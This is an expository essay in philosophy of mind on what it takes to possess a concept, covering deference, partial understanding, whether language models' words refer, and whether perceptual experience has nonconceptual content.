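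The man would fail a strict sorting test, and he does not know that having arthritis implies having a joint problem. He does better on the reflective standard, since he recognises his mistake once the doctor points it out. But the comparison between the two communities raises a problem for all three standards. If the man's own abilities are the same in both situations but his concepts differ, those abilities cannot determine which concepts he has. A defender of the standards can reply that his abilities do differ, because he can learn about arthritis from his doctor only in the original situation. That may be true, but he has this ability only as a member of a community.

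According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, many philosophers rejected Burge's conclusion at first, but few still denied it by the early 21st century. One critic, McKinsey, doubts that Burge's example shows that belief contents in general depend on the community. Deference also has limits. It can't help a pigeon, which has no experts to rely on, and it requires some competence from speakers. Wikforss's *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* reports that Burge thinks someone who sincerely claims to drink orangutans for breakfast probably means orange juice. Putnam similarly held that a speaker who has the word "tiger" must have some of the standard beliefs about tigers, such as that they have stripes.

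It is hard to say how much competence a concept requires. In *Metaphysics of concepts*, Bulov (2023) argues that a concept is an ability that coordinates other abilities, such as recognising dogs, comparing them with other things and using the word "dog". He describes a woman who chats about tomtits and knows that they have black heads and yellow bands, but thinks they are mammals. Bulov denies that she has the concept TOMTIT, because she cannot categorise them properly. Yet her mistake looks much like that of Burge's patient. If a friend told her that tomtits are birds, she would presumably say that she had been wrong about tomtits, and to be wrong about them she must already have had beliefs about them.

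### Experts who reject the obvious

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson gives examples of people who, unlike Burge's patient, don't need an expert to correct them. He uses them to argue against the idea that anyone who understands certain sentences must accept them. The University of Notre Dame's course handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) describes his examples, in which two people reject the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he rejects the sentence. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague and that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, so he concludes that the sentence about every vixen is not true either. Both have published on the logic of "every" and insist that they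 are using the word in its ordinary sense. Williamson thinks they are competent speakers with odd opinions.

A real example involves modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer B from "if A then B" and A. Many philosophers have thought that nobody could understand "if" without accepting it. But in 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples. Before the American election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew this had good reason to believe two things:

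- A Republican will win.
- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, since Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Most philosophers still think modus ponens is valid and that something else is wrong with the example. Williamson's argument works either way. If McGee is right, understanding "if" cannot require accepting every inference of this form. If he is wrong, he has made a mistake about logic, but it is hard to believe he doesn't know what "if" means.

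Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, answers that an expert can reject an inference because of a theory and still find it compelling when she considers it on its own. Similarly, people who have measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion know that they are equal but still see one as longer. Boghossian thinks that understanding requires only finding the inference compelling in this way, which is what Peacocke meant by "primitively compelling".

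Williamson replies that an expert could gradually stop feeling even the pull of an inference. Boghossian calls this expert Vanna and has her give up the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple". If Vanna says she sees why people accept it but thinks it breaks down in quantum mechanics, she still has the concept AND. If she says she has no idea why anyone would accept it, apart from indoctrination, it is no longer clear that she has the same concept as the rest of us. Williamson points out that she remembers accepting the inference, expects others to accept it and can talk to them fluently about it. Boghossian challenges him to describe a case that involves no theory, such as a child who learns "and" for the first time and never finds the inference at all plausible. The challenge is fair, and it also shows that McGee's example proves little against Boghossian,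 because McGee's objection concerns conditionals that contain other conditionals and gives no reason to think he found simpler cases of modus ponens uncompelling.

Paolo Casalegno tried to meet a challenge of this kind by imagining a woman whose disability prevents her from making any inferences. She can still describe what she sees, and says "The box is red and the book is blue" when that is the case. Casalegno thought we would take her "and" to mean what ours does. Boghossian replies that she might possess the concept but would lack full mastery of it, which is what his theory is about. He adds that it is hard to see how she could show her grasp of "if" by describing scenes. He also points out that she still has an ability involving "and". Her case suggests that different people can have the same concept through different abilities, but not that someone could have it without any.

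Wikforss draws a similar lesson from Williamson's examples. In one, which comes from Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, a speaker says that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult. Williamson suggests that the speaker might explain away the evidence with odd theories, such as that polluted local water slows development, or that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen to vote. This speaker seems to be a competent user of "adult" who has a silly theory, but someone who kept calling three-year-olds adults for no reason would not seem to understand the word. Wikforss concludes that no single belief is compulsory, but that a speaker's beliefs as a whole must make enough sense for us to interpret the word in the usual way.

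Williamson says the stories are only an aid to communication. He thinks speakers fail to understand a word when they have too little causal interaction with the social practice of using it. Wikforss objects that people who have never had any contact can share a concept, and that contact with a community produces understanding only if it already involves communication. Her account better explains why Williamson's examples are convincing. Peter counts as disagreeing with us about one sentence because he agrees with us about so much else, including what a fox would be if there were any.

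### Which inferences, which conditions, which concept?

Fodor goes further and argues that having a concept does not consist in any ability to infer or sort. He first considers inference. Suppose that having TREE requires being ready to make every valid inference that involves trees, or every one that a particular person accepts. Almost everyone has some eccentric belief about trees, so no two people would share the concept, and nobody could change their mind about trees without losing it. If having TREE requires only some of these inferences, there must be a principled difference between the inferences that belong to the concept and those that merely reflect facts about trees. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction, and Fodor thinks that nobody has explained what would put an inference on one side or the other. For example, he sees no reason to believe the common claim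 that UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR.

Wikforss's proposal falls between these options. Many different patterns of belief might give someone the concept TREE, just as many different sets of votes can elect the same candidate without any single voter being decisive. No particular belief would then be necessary, and two people could share the concept while disagreeing about trees. This answers the worry about eccentric beliefs, but the proposal still needs a rule for which patterns count. Wikforss suggests only that the rule would involve interpreting people as reasonable.

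Fodor's second argument is that having a concept doesn't depend on being able to sort things by whether they fall under it. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some are too far away for their light ever to reach us and others died long ago without a trace. At most, then, having DOG could require recognising good examples in favourable conditions. But good examples and favourable conditions don't combine the way concepts do. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, and night-fliers at night. Fodor invents the night-flying bluebird, which we might recognise best by a song it sings after dark. Someone could be good at recognising both bluebirds and night-fliers without having any idea how to recognise a night-flying bluebird. Yet anyone who can think about bluebirds and about flying at night can think about night-flying bluebirds. Pet fish raise the same difficulty, because a good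 example of a pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

This is a convincing argument against requiring a sorting ability for every concept. A defender could require it only for simple concepts such as BLUE, and say that people build complex ones from simple ones. But then the discrimination standard would no longer explain what having a concept is in general.

His third argument is that the sorting requirement is circular. Suppose dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG could then sort dogs from other things perfectly. We might find out which concept they were using by showing them a dog that didn't bark. With some concepts, though, even imaginary cases would not help. Every triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle. A person who sorts shapes by their angles and another who sorts them by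 their sides will agree about every possible figure, though each may lack the other's concept. Fodor concludes that sorting shows someone has TRIANGLE only if they are sorting by whether things are triangles, which requires already having TRIANGLE. He thinks Peacocke's condition for conjunction is circular too, because a thinker has to understand the premises before recognising that an inference from them is valid.

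The reflective standard is especially open to this objection, because recognising an instance as an instance presupposes the concept. But a circular requirement can still be true. Nobody could recognise a triangle as a triangle without having the concept, and perhaps nobody could have the concept without being able to recognise some triangles as triangles. If Fodor is right, the requirement doesn't explain what having a concept is, but we may still be able to use it to identify who has one.

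### Thinking about dogs as such

Fodor instead holds that having the concept DOG is simply being able to think about dogs as such. This fits the cases of half-understanding well, since Burge's patient can think about arthritis as such and still be wrong about where it occurs. It also explains why someone who has BLUEBIRD and NIGHT-FLYING can combine them, since Fodor's account doesn't require them to be able to recognise the bird.

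The account is much less helpful when people disagree about whether a creature has a concept. A pigeon that pecks at photographs of people may or may not be thinking about people as such, and Fodor gives no test for this. An experimenter would have to see what the bird does with dummies, or whether it can use new evidence that a person is nearby. A test might also show which concept the person who sorts triangles is using. If we covered the corners of a figure but left parts of all three sides visible, someone who knew only about sides could sort it easily, while someone who knew only about angles might be stuck. So the evidence that someone can think about triangles as such comes from the same kinds of abilities that other theories say make up the concept.

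Fodor would not mind this, because he accuses his opponents of confusing how we find out what someone means with what meaning is. Doctors diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash. But doctors can say what measles is and how it causes the rash, whereas "being able to think about dogs as such" explains very little about what is going on in someone who has DOG. Fodor's causal theory of what mental symbols stand for may fill some of the gap, but it will not distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, because whatever reliably responds to triangles also reliably responds to trilaterals. Fodor would need to add something about how the two symbols differ.

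In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, Colin McGinn objects that Fodor has himself identified concepts with an ability. McGinn suggests that someone with a terrible headache or a brain injury might keep a concept without being able to think with it, just as a paralysed person may have legs without being able to walk. He also asks what counts as thinking. If an animal can have something in mind without having a concept of it, then being able to think about a thing in this loose sense is not enough for having the concept. But if the thinking has to be conceptual, the definition is circular. This second problem is more serious because it reopens the old dispute. Davidson could agree that having DOG is being able to think about dogs as such, and add that only creatures with language can think.

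### Possession and mastery

Several philosophers who set demanding conditions for having a concept reply that they do not count half-understanding as having one. In *A Study of Concepts*, Peacocke distinguishes possession conditions from attribution conditions. A possession condition describes someone with full mastery of the concept. An attribution condition specifies when a report of someone's belief is true, and people can meet it by deferring to others. So it can be true that the patient "believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" even though he does not meet the possession condition for ARTHRITIS.

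Verdejo argues that this does not answer Burge, who was making a claim about the man's state of mind and not just about how we report it. If the man is not thinking with ARTHRITIS, he must be thinking with some other concept, and it is hard to say which. Verdejo also describes a woman who uses "animal" as biologists do, except that she denies that sponges are animals. If having ANIMAL requires full mastery, she has only a private concept, TANIMAL, which covers all animals except sponges. Most people would likewise have only private concepts in place of most shared ones, and in ordinary disagreements they would be talking past each other.

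Deference also does not explain every case of half-understanding. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, thought that atoms were indivisible. He had nobody to defer to, because he understood atoms better than anyone else then. Newton and Leibniz could reason well about limits long before Karl Weierstrass defined them precisely, and Peacocke holds that they had an implicit grasp of the concept that would have let them recognize the definition as right. As Verdejo points out, this is harder to say of Dalton, whose view of atoms contained a mistake. Yet we want to say that he was wrong about atoms. According to Verdejo, Peacocke's later work seems to allow that someone can possess a concept with only a partial grasp of it.

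*A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* (Bealer 1998) allows for partial understanding by distinguishing two senses of having a concept. A person has a concept in the nominal sense if they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes that involve it. Burge's patient qualifies, as does someone who is unsure whether a contract has to be in writing. A person has the concept in the full sense, or "determinately", if they have such attitudes without mistakes or gaps in their understanding, and not merely because of how other people describe them.

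Bealer also proposes a positive test of full understanding, based on what seems true to a person who considers a question carefully. He imagines a logician who invents a sign that could mean either "there is an F" or "the property of being F has an instance". These are true in exactly the same cases, so the logician's ordinary use of the sign does not settle which it means. But if he fully understands both the sign and the question, the correct meaning will seem right to him on reflection. Someone with the concept TRIANGLE might similarly find it obvious that they were thinking about angles. This test needs a subject who can consider questions about meaning, so it is of little use with pigeons.

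Mark Siebel makes a related proposal in *A puzzle about concept possession* (2005), that "possesses the concept" has two senses. It seems trivial that a person who believes that whales are fish must possess the concepts WHALE and FISH. But many theories of concept possession require so much that, if they were right, people could not have many of the beliefs they obviously have. Siebel's solution is that having a belief requires possession only in an undemanding sense, while the theories are about a stronger sense, which we could express as knowing what whales are.

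Distinguishing between having a concept and mastering it removes some of the disagreement between the rival standards. A three-year-old who picks out the purple lollipop can have the concept PURPLE without being able to justify calling the lollipop purple. Boghossian's account of AND and Peacocke's early conditions are explicitly about mastery, so a person who falls short of them may still have the concept. Much of the justificatory standard is also more plausible as an account of mastery, since we expect someone who really knows what a contract is to be able to say what would count as one.

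But Davidson, Brandom and McDowell would not all accept this settlement. When Davidson denied that a dog has the concept CAT, he meant that it had no beliefs about cats at all, so he was denying it the concept even in the undemanding sense. That sense requires less than mastery, but the distinction leaves open whether it requires language, some awareness of error or only flexible sorting. Burge's patient is little help here, because he already has a language and many other beliefs.

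Partial understanding also makes it harder to say which concept someone has. If knowing that sofas are upholstered things with a seat and a back is enough for having SOFA, it should be enough for ARMCHAIR too. Verdejo calls this the determination challenge. *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession* (2014), his earlier paper with Xavier de Donato, presents it as a dilemma. If a theory's possession conditions allow for partial understanding, they do not determine which concept a person has, and if they exclude it, they apply to too few people. The patient's community can explain why he has ARTHRITIS and not THARTHRITIS. For Dalton, and for any animal that has concepts, the explanation must be something else, such as their causal relations to the things they think about.

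### Could a language model defer?

A language model learns words from text by people who know what the words mean, so perhaps it can rely on them as Putnam relied on people who could recognise elms. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a version of this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of axioms that Richard Dedekind in fact discovered, but they still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others whose use goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, which may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

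Patrick Butlin takes an intermediate position in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argues that a model that performs only linguistic tasks cannot represent objects outside language, and so cannot understand words for them. But a chatbot might have tasks that concern the world, such as helping a customer. Butlin thinks such a system could share our concepts by deferring to us, even without senses.

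Putnam was more sceptical about machines. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined one that could converse about apples but could not perceive them or act on them. It would talk the same way if all the apples disappeared, and he thought its link to apples through its programmers was too weak for it to refer to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that a historian's talk of Peano does not depend on Peano still being alive. In a 2024 reply, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions, but warn against extending it to language in general.

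Even if a model's words refer, the model may not have the concepts. A photocopy of a letter about elms contains words that refer to elms, but the photocopier has no concept of an elm. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) argue that even new sentences from a language model could inherit their meaning from human text in a similar way. They find it harder to explain how a model could introduce a new name for a new thing unless it has beliefs and intentions. Burge's patient, by contrast, had beliefs about his disease and wanted them to be right, and his reliance on his doctor helped determine what they were about. Deference can do the same for a language model only if the model has beliefs.

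## Does perception need concepts, and why does the answer depend on the standard?

Someone who believes they have arthritis must have the concept ARTHRITIS, at least in an undemanding sense. It is less obvious that someone looking at a paint chart needs a concept for each of the forty greens on it. Conceptualists hold that people can perceive things only in ways for which they have concepts, and nonconceptualists deny this. The modern dispute began with Gareth Evans, who argued in *The Varieties of Reference* that sensory information is nonconceptual until a thinker applies concepts to it.

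Both sides usually agree that an experience has content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way and is accurate only if the world is that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state is nonconceptual if someone can be in it without possessing the concepts needed to specify its content. Philosophers usually contrast such states with beliefs. A physicist could describe a parked car in terms of particles, but this would be a poor account of the owner's belief that the car is in the driveway, because the owner doesn't think of it that way. Many philosophers conclude that a description of someone's belief should use only concepts the person has. Nonconceptualists accept that a description of an experience should be faithful to how things appear to the perceiver, but they think things can appear in ways the perceiver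 has no concepts for.

The definition leaves open what it takes to possess a concept. Eva Schmidt's *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* (2015) gives the example of her infant daughter, who crawls towards a blue ball and grasps it. The child evidently sees the ball, but Schmidt thinks the child is arguably not sophisticated enough to have the concepts BLUE and BALL, which would make her experience nonconceptual. On the discrimination standard, the crawling and grasping might instead be evidence that she has both concepts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if having a concept requires only telling things apart or acting on them suitably, any evidence that infants and animals represent the world is also evidence that they represent it conceptually.

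### Seeing as a reason for believing

The main argument for conceptualism concerns how experience supports belief. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, describes seeing a yellow cup and believing that it is yellow. The experience seems to be a reason for the belief and not just its cause. This would be easy to explain if seeing and believing were both attitudes to the same proposition, that the cup is yellow. To form the belief, the perceiver would only have to accept what the experience presents.

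John McDowell argues in *Mind and World* that experience must be conceptual to play this role. Heck (2000) explains in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* that, for McDowell, a state without conceptual content cannot be a reason for a belief. When people say they believe a cup is yellow because of how it looks, they seem to be giving their reason and not just reporting a cause. This counts against the reply that experiences give us knowledge simply by causing mostly true beliefs, whether or not they are reasons.

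McDowell's argument requires all experience to be conceptual, or at least all experience that can justify a belief. A nonconceptual experience that justifies a belief would therefore be a counterexample, and most of the debate has been about whether colour provides one.

### More shades than concepts

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. English has about eleven basic colour terms, while estimates of the number of shades people can distinguish run from about a million to ten million. Suppose someone judges two chips to be red but sees that their shades differ slightly. If the only concept they have for either shade is RED, their experience represents a difference that their concepts do not capture.

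McDowell replies that Evans overlooked demonstrative concepts, which pick something out by pointing to it. A person looking at one of the chips can think that *that shade* would suit the bedroom. The concept is exactly as specific as the sample, however few colour words the person knows. McDowell adds that the ability to think about the shade must outlast the sample, if only briefly. Otherwise the thought would not be independent enough of the thing that makes it true. Wittgenstein imagined someone who says "I know how tall I am" and proves it by putting a hand on top of his head. A thought about a shade would be similarly empty if nobody could have it without the sample in view.

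Sean Kelly examines this requirement in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). He calls it the re-identification condition and accepts it. He imagines a subject who consistently says that a triangle and a square have different shapes. An examiner then presents the same triangle ten times and each time asks whether it is the shape that was on the left before. The subject says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we would have to deny that the subject has the concept they might try to express by "that shape".

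He then imagines the same result with two similar greens. The subject can always tell them apart side by side but answers at random when shown one of them later. Many people have had this problem when choosing paint. They prefer one of two chips, drop both, and cannot tell which was which. If having the concept THAT SHADE requires being able to re-identify the shade, these people saw the shade without having the concept. They also could not rely on an expert for the concept, as Burge's patient relied on his doctor, because a demonstrative concept requires its possessor to have perceived the thing.

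Kelly argues mainly from what is conceivable. This is fair against McDowell because he claims that experience must be conceptual, so even one possible perceiver who could discriminate shades well but not remember them would refute him. McDowell could deny that such a person has real experiences of the two shades, but then conceptualism would be true by definition. A more promising reply is that the person has a single experience of *that difference* between the colour chips, rather than two experiences of different shades. Kelly says he is unsure how to rule this out, but he suspects that people could also see differences between colour pairs without being able to re-identify those differences later.

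### What people remember of a colour

Diana Raffman had already used facts about memory against conceptualism in 1995. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, sets out her argument roughly as follows, for two blues that people can tell apart side by side but not when they see one after the other:

1. The two blues produce different experiences even when someone sees them one after the other.
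2. To have a concept of the earlier blue, the person must be able to remember it when the later one appears.
3. If conceptualism is true, the person needs a concept of the earlier blue to have the experience it produces.
4. The person cannot tell the later blue from the earlier one, so they have not remembered the earlier one.
5. Therefore, the person experienced the earlier blue without having a concept of it, and conceptualism is false.

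Experiments support the claim that memory for colour is less precise than perception. In *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others* (Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2015), participants saw a small square in one of 180 hues and clicked on the matching hue on a colour wheel. In one version, the square stayed on the screen with the wheel. In another, it disappeared after a tenth of a second, and the wheel appeared nine-tenths of a second later. After this delay, people's matches varied more. The matches also shifted away from the boundaries between colour categories and towards their centres, so people tended to match a greenish blue to a more typical blue.

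The same drift appeared, though less strongly, when the square was still in view, so forgetting cannot explain all of it. Bae and colleagues propose that people represent a colour by estimating its place on a continuous scale while also assigning it to a category such as blue. Only three people did the version with the delay, but the basic finding is consistent with other work. Wilschut and Mathôt (2022), in *Interactions Between Visual Working Memory, Attention, and Color Categories*, report that people typically remember colours as closer to the category's prototype than they were.

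These results favour Kelly and Raffman on the facts about memory, but do not settle the argument. People's matches after a delay were still related to the hue they had seen, so they could recognise it to some extent, and McDowell required only a short-lived ability to do so. But this ability seems to be coarser than what people can see, so it supports a concept of something like a narrow range of blues rather than of one exact shade. The category label in the model is coarser still. It need not be a concept in any demanding sense, since *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli* (2023) reports that crows and their relatives also sort continuous stimuli into categories when they hold them in memory.

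Mandik defends conceptualism by rejecting the first premise. He suggests that each of the two blues looks simply light blue when people see it separately, and that one looks darker than the other only when they are side by side. People could then capture what they see with ordinary concepts such as LIGHT BLUE and DARKER THAN, without demonstratives. Surroundings do change how colours look, and can make the same chip look grey in one setting and bright yellow in another. But Mandik admits that this version of his view has trouble with experiments that control for surroundings. It is also hard to believe that a blue chip on its own looks no more specific than "light blue". Heck takes nearly the opposite view, that whatever looks blue always looks some particular shade of blue.

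Another way to defend McDowell is to drop the memory requirement, as Philippe Chuard does in *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification* (2006). In an example of his that Mandik quotes, a woman loses all memory of her own life but keeps her general knowledge. She cannot say whether a triangle is the same shape she saw earlier, but she can still see that it is a triangle. So having the concept TRIANGLE does not require remembering past encounters with triangles. The example does not help much with shades, because the woman can identify a triangle seen on its own, while Kelly's subject cannot identify the green that way.

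Even if people have a demonstrative concept for every shade they see, that does not show that they need the concept to see the shade. They may be able to form the concept only because they already see the shade. Heck and others make this objection, and Bill Brewer, who defends a view close to McDowell's, answers that seeing a shade and having a thought that contains the concept are the same thing. If so, the experience does not have to come before the concept. But then a creature that cannot have such thoughts cannot have such experiences, which makes it hard to explain what animals see.

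### Animals and infants

Christopher Peacocke came to regard the perception of animals and infants as the most important reason for thinking that experience has nonconceptual content. A dog or a baby seems to see a brown tree on green grass much as an adult does. If the dog and the baby lack the concepts BROWN and TREE, their experience is nonconceptual. If adults share this kind of experience, theirs is too, at least in part. McDowell rejects the last step. He agrees that animals are sensitive to their surroundings, but holds that having concepts gives human perception a different form.

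Nonconceptualists also have to show that infants lack the relevant concepts. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants watched a screen swing back like a drawbridge until they were used to it. An experimenter then put an object in its path, and the infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the object. Elizabeth Spelke took such evidence to show that infants have an early concept of an object and use it in simple physical reasoning. But a philosopher who accepts Evans's Generality Constraint might disagree. By that standard, an infant's representation of an object is not a concept if the infant can use it only to track where things go and cannot combine it freely with the rest of what it knows. The two sides can therefore agree about what the infant does and still disagree about whether its perception is conceptual.

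In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that infants aged roughly six to eleven months see colours but do not have colour concepts. Experiments Teresa Wilcox reported in 1999 give this some support. Infants saw one object go behind a screen and a different-looking one come out. At four and a half months, they seemed to infer that there were two objects if the shapes differed. They did not seem to infer this from colour alone until eleven and a half months, although infants can tell colours apart much earlier. The younger infants may have had no concept of the colours they saw, or they may not have treated colour as a good guide to whether something was the same object. Under the discrimination standard, an infant who reliably tells blue from green already has the concept BLUE in either case.

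### Four perceivers

The table applies each standard to a pigeon, an infant, an adult, and an expert chicken-sexer who cannot say which visual cue they use.

| Perceiver | Discrimination standard | Reflective standard | Justificatory standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pigeon seeing red | Has RED if it reliably sorts red things from others | Has RED on Allen's version if it detects its sorting errors and learns from them; lacks it on Davidson's | Has RED on a weak version if it draws some inferences from a thing's being red; lacks it on Brandom's and McDowell's |
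| An infant seeing a blue ball | Has BLUE and BALL if she reliably tells blue things and balls from others | Uncertain on Allen's version; lacks both on Davidson's | May have BALL on a weak version, for example if she expects it to roll, but BLUE is more doubtful; lacks both on strong versions |
| An adult seeing a shade she cannot name | Has THAT SHADE if noticing a difference side by side is enough; lacks it if she must pick out the shade on its own | Has it if she can recognise the shade later and find out that she was wrong about it | Has it if she need only reason about the shade while looking at it; may lack it if the ability must outlast the sample |
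| An expert sorting chicks without knowing how | Has MALE, and arguably a concept of the cue | Has MALE, but lacks a concept of the cue if she cannot recognise it as a feature of the chick | Has MALE if she knows what follows from a chick's being male; lacks a concept of the cue |

A state is nonconceptual if a perceiver can be in it without having the relevant concepts, so one perceiver who sees red but lacks the concept RED is enough to show that seeing red is nonconceptual. On Davidson's or McDowell's standard, a pigeon that sees red is such a perceiver, provided that it really represents red and that its state is of the same kind as ours. On the discrimination standard it is not, because the sorting that shows that the pigeon sees red also shows that it has RED. Ruling out the pigeon doesn't prove that seeing red is conceptual. The same reasoning applies to the infant.

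The adult's case is different because the verdict depends on whether she must be able to recognise the shade later, as Kelly requires, and this question arises within each standard. Telling two greens apart when they are side by side is a different ability from picking out a particular green when it appears alone. The pigeons that found people in photographs needed something like the second ability, since they judged one picture at a time. A minimalist who requires reliable sorting over time therefore has as much reason as McDowell to accept Kelly's condition.

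The expert has MALE on any reasonable standard, but MALE is probably not part of how the chick looks to her. Her experience more likely represents a small bump or curve. She may respond to this cue without having a concept of it, which would make her perception of it nonconceptual on the two stricter standards. A conceptualist could reply that an early stage of her visual system registers the cue but the cue never enters her experience. Many conceptualists accept nonconceptual states of that kind, because their claim is about the conscious experiences that give people reasons for belief.

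### Different states or different contents?

So far the choice of standard has made a large difference. But Heck distinguishes two claims people make when they say that perception is nonconceptual. On the *state view*, someone can be in a perceptual state without possessing the concepts that specify its content. On the *content view*, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The state view could be true even if the content view is false. For example, someone without the concept of magenta might see a flower as magenta, someone with the concept might believe that it is magenta, and the perception and the belief could have the same content.

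If so, the argument from shades establishes at most the state view. It shows that people can see colours for which they have no concepts, but not that seeing represents those colours differently from belief. The same is true of the argument from infants and animals. Jeff Speaks made this objection in *Is There a Problem about Nonconceptual Content?* (2005), and also argued that much of the debate rests on mistaken assumptions about what possessing a concept requires. He thinks no one has given a good reason to abandon the natural view that people can believe exactly what they see. The objection is correct about the arguments as philosophers usually state them, since the number of colour concepts a person has implies nothing about the kind of content their perception has.

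José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio have tried to connect the state view to the content view. Bermúdez asks why believing that a flower is magenta should require the concept of magenta if seeing it as magenta doesn't. The natural explanation is that the two states have different kinds of content. Toribio argues that a description of a state's content has to be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its abilities, so it would be wrong to attribute conceptual content to a creature without concepts. If she is right, the standard for possessing a concept also affects the content view. But a defender of the state view can reject her argument by saying that belief takes part in inference, which may require concepts, while an experience with the same content may only have to guide a hand movement.

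Schmidt thinks we should ask whether perceivers must exercise concepts, not whether they must possess them. A perceiver might have to possess certain concepts without using them in perceiving, just as a person must have an address to have a German bank account, though this tells us nothing about what a bank account is or what is in it. She defines a conceptual state as one that a person can be in only by exercising the relevant concepts. This makes the discrimination standard less decisive, because a pigeon could have the concept RED without exercising it every time it sees red. A strict standard still matters, since nobody can exercise a concept they do not have.

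It can be hard to tell whether someone is exercising a concept in perception or the concept is merely affecting what they perceive. In an experiment Hansen and colleagues published in 2006, people adjusted the colour of a banana on a screen until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, and a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Knowing that bananas are yellow had apparently changed how the picture looked. But the philosopher Fiona Macpherson argues that someone with no concept of bananas or yellow could have an experience with the same yellowish look. If so, the experience does not require the concepts that helped to produce it.

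### Contents like maps

Heck supports the content view with an argument about structure that does not depend on counting concepts. People's beliefs normally satisfy Evans's Generality Constraint, and Heck holds that the recombinable structure that explains this is what makes a belief's content conceptual. If the content of other states lacks this structure, it is a different kind of content.

The mental map people have of a city is an example. Beliefs can be negated, as in the belief that the library is not north of the station, and joined with "or", but maps can't. No map is the negation of a map of Boston, and no map can represent that either this map or that one is right. When someone learns that a shop has moved, they in effect move one marker, which changes the shop's relation to everything nearby at once. A list of sentences could record the same facts, but there is no single correct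 way to divide the map into sentences.

Heck thinks visual experience resembles a map in this respect. A person looking at a wall may see that a small patch is all one colour, but may have to look around and decide whether the whole wall is. Or suppose someone sees a grid of a hundred patches in various blues, and the top left and bottom right patches are exactly alike and even look alike. The person may still be unable to say whether they match. By contrast, someone who believes that a laptop and a car are both grey can tell that they believe the same thing about each. So the person looking at the grid does not seem to be applying one concept to both patches. These are observations about what seeing is like, and Heck says experiments would have to confirm them.

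Peacocke offers the most detailed account of what such content might be. In *A Study of Concepts*, he describes the space around a perceiver using a point of origin in the perceiver's body and axes such as up and down, left and right, and front and back. For every point the perceiver can discriminate, the description specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Peacocke calls the resulting set of ways of filling the space *scenario content*, and the experience is accurate if the actual space is filled in one of these ways. The perceiver does not need the concepts SATURATION or AXIS, and the content does not have to include colour names or distances in metres or inches.

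A scenario leaves out some of how things look. A square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, though its surfaces are in the same places either way. Peacocke adds another layer of nonconceptual content to account for this. Someone who sees the shape as a tilted square sees it as symmetrical about lines through the middle of its sides, while someone who sees it as a diamond sees it as symmetrical about lines through its corners. Neither needs the concept of symmetry to see the shape that way.

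If experience has scenario content, it is nonconceptual in a sense that the table does not capture. An adult who had a name for every shade and could justify every colour judgement would still see the world through a scenario. The pigeon might too, whether or not it has RED. Changing the standard for possessing a concept would not change the kind of content either of them has. So the standard matters to the state view and to the arguments from shades, animals and infants, as usually presented, but it does not settle the whole dispute. On the content view, it can affect only whether we call scenarios "nonconceptual". A minimalist who does not accept the Generality Constraint might say that a scenario involves simple concepts, but would still have to agree that its structure differs from a belief's.

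Some philosophers do not accept that perception and belief differ in content. In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell gave up the view that experience has the form of a proposition but still held that it is conceptual. Settegast (2023) interprets him as holding that thought and experience can have the same content in different forms, with language carrying it in thought and sensory character carrying it in experience. This would explain why seeing feels so different from thinking, but it does not yet explain why perception, unlike belief, never represents alternatives joined by "or".

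### How a scenario could justify a belief

The content view makes McDowell's question about reasons harder. If an experience has the same content as a belief, a person can form the belief by accepting what they see, but nobody can simply believe a scenario. Peacocke answers that some concepts are partly defined by their relation to ways of perceiving. To have the concept SQUARE, a person must be ready to judge that something is square when it looks a certain way, which the scenario and its symmetries specify. On this account, the link between the concept and that way of perceiving explains why someone who sees a window this way and judges it to be square is judging rationally.

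Brewer objects that this does not show how the person appreciates the experience as a reason. Arnon Cahen raised a related worry in 2019, that a scenario describes the space around the perceiver, whereas a reason has to count in favour of a belief from the perceiver's own point of view. In *Yes, We Can*, Schmidt replies that scenarios can reflect this point of view, because they leave out whatever the perceiver cannot see. If a cupboard hides a cat, the cat is not part of the scenario, and the perceiver has no visual reason to believe it is there.

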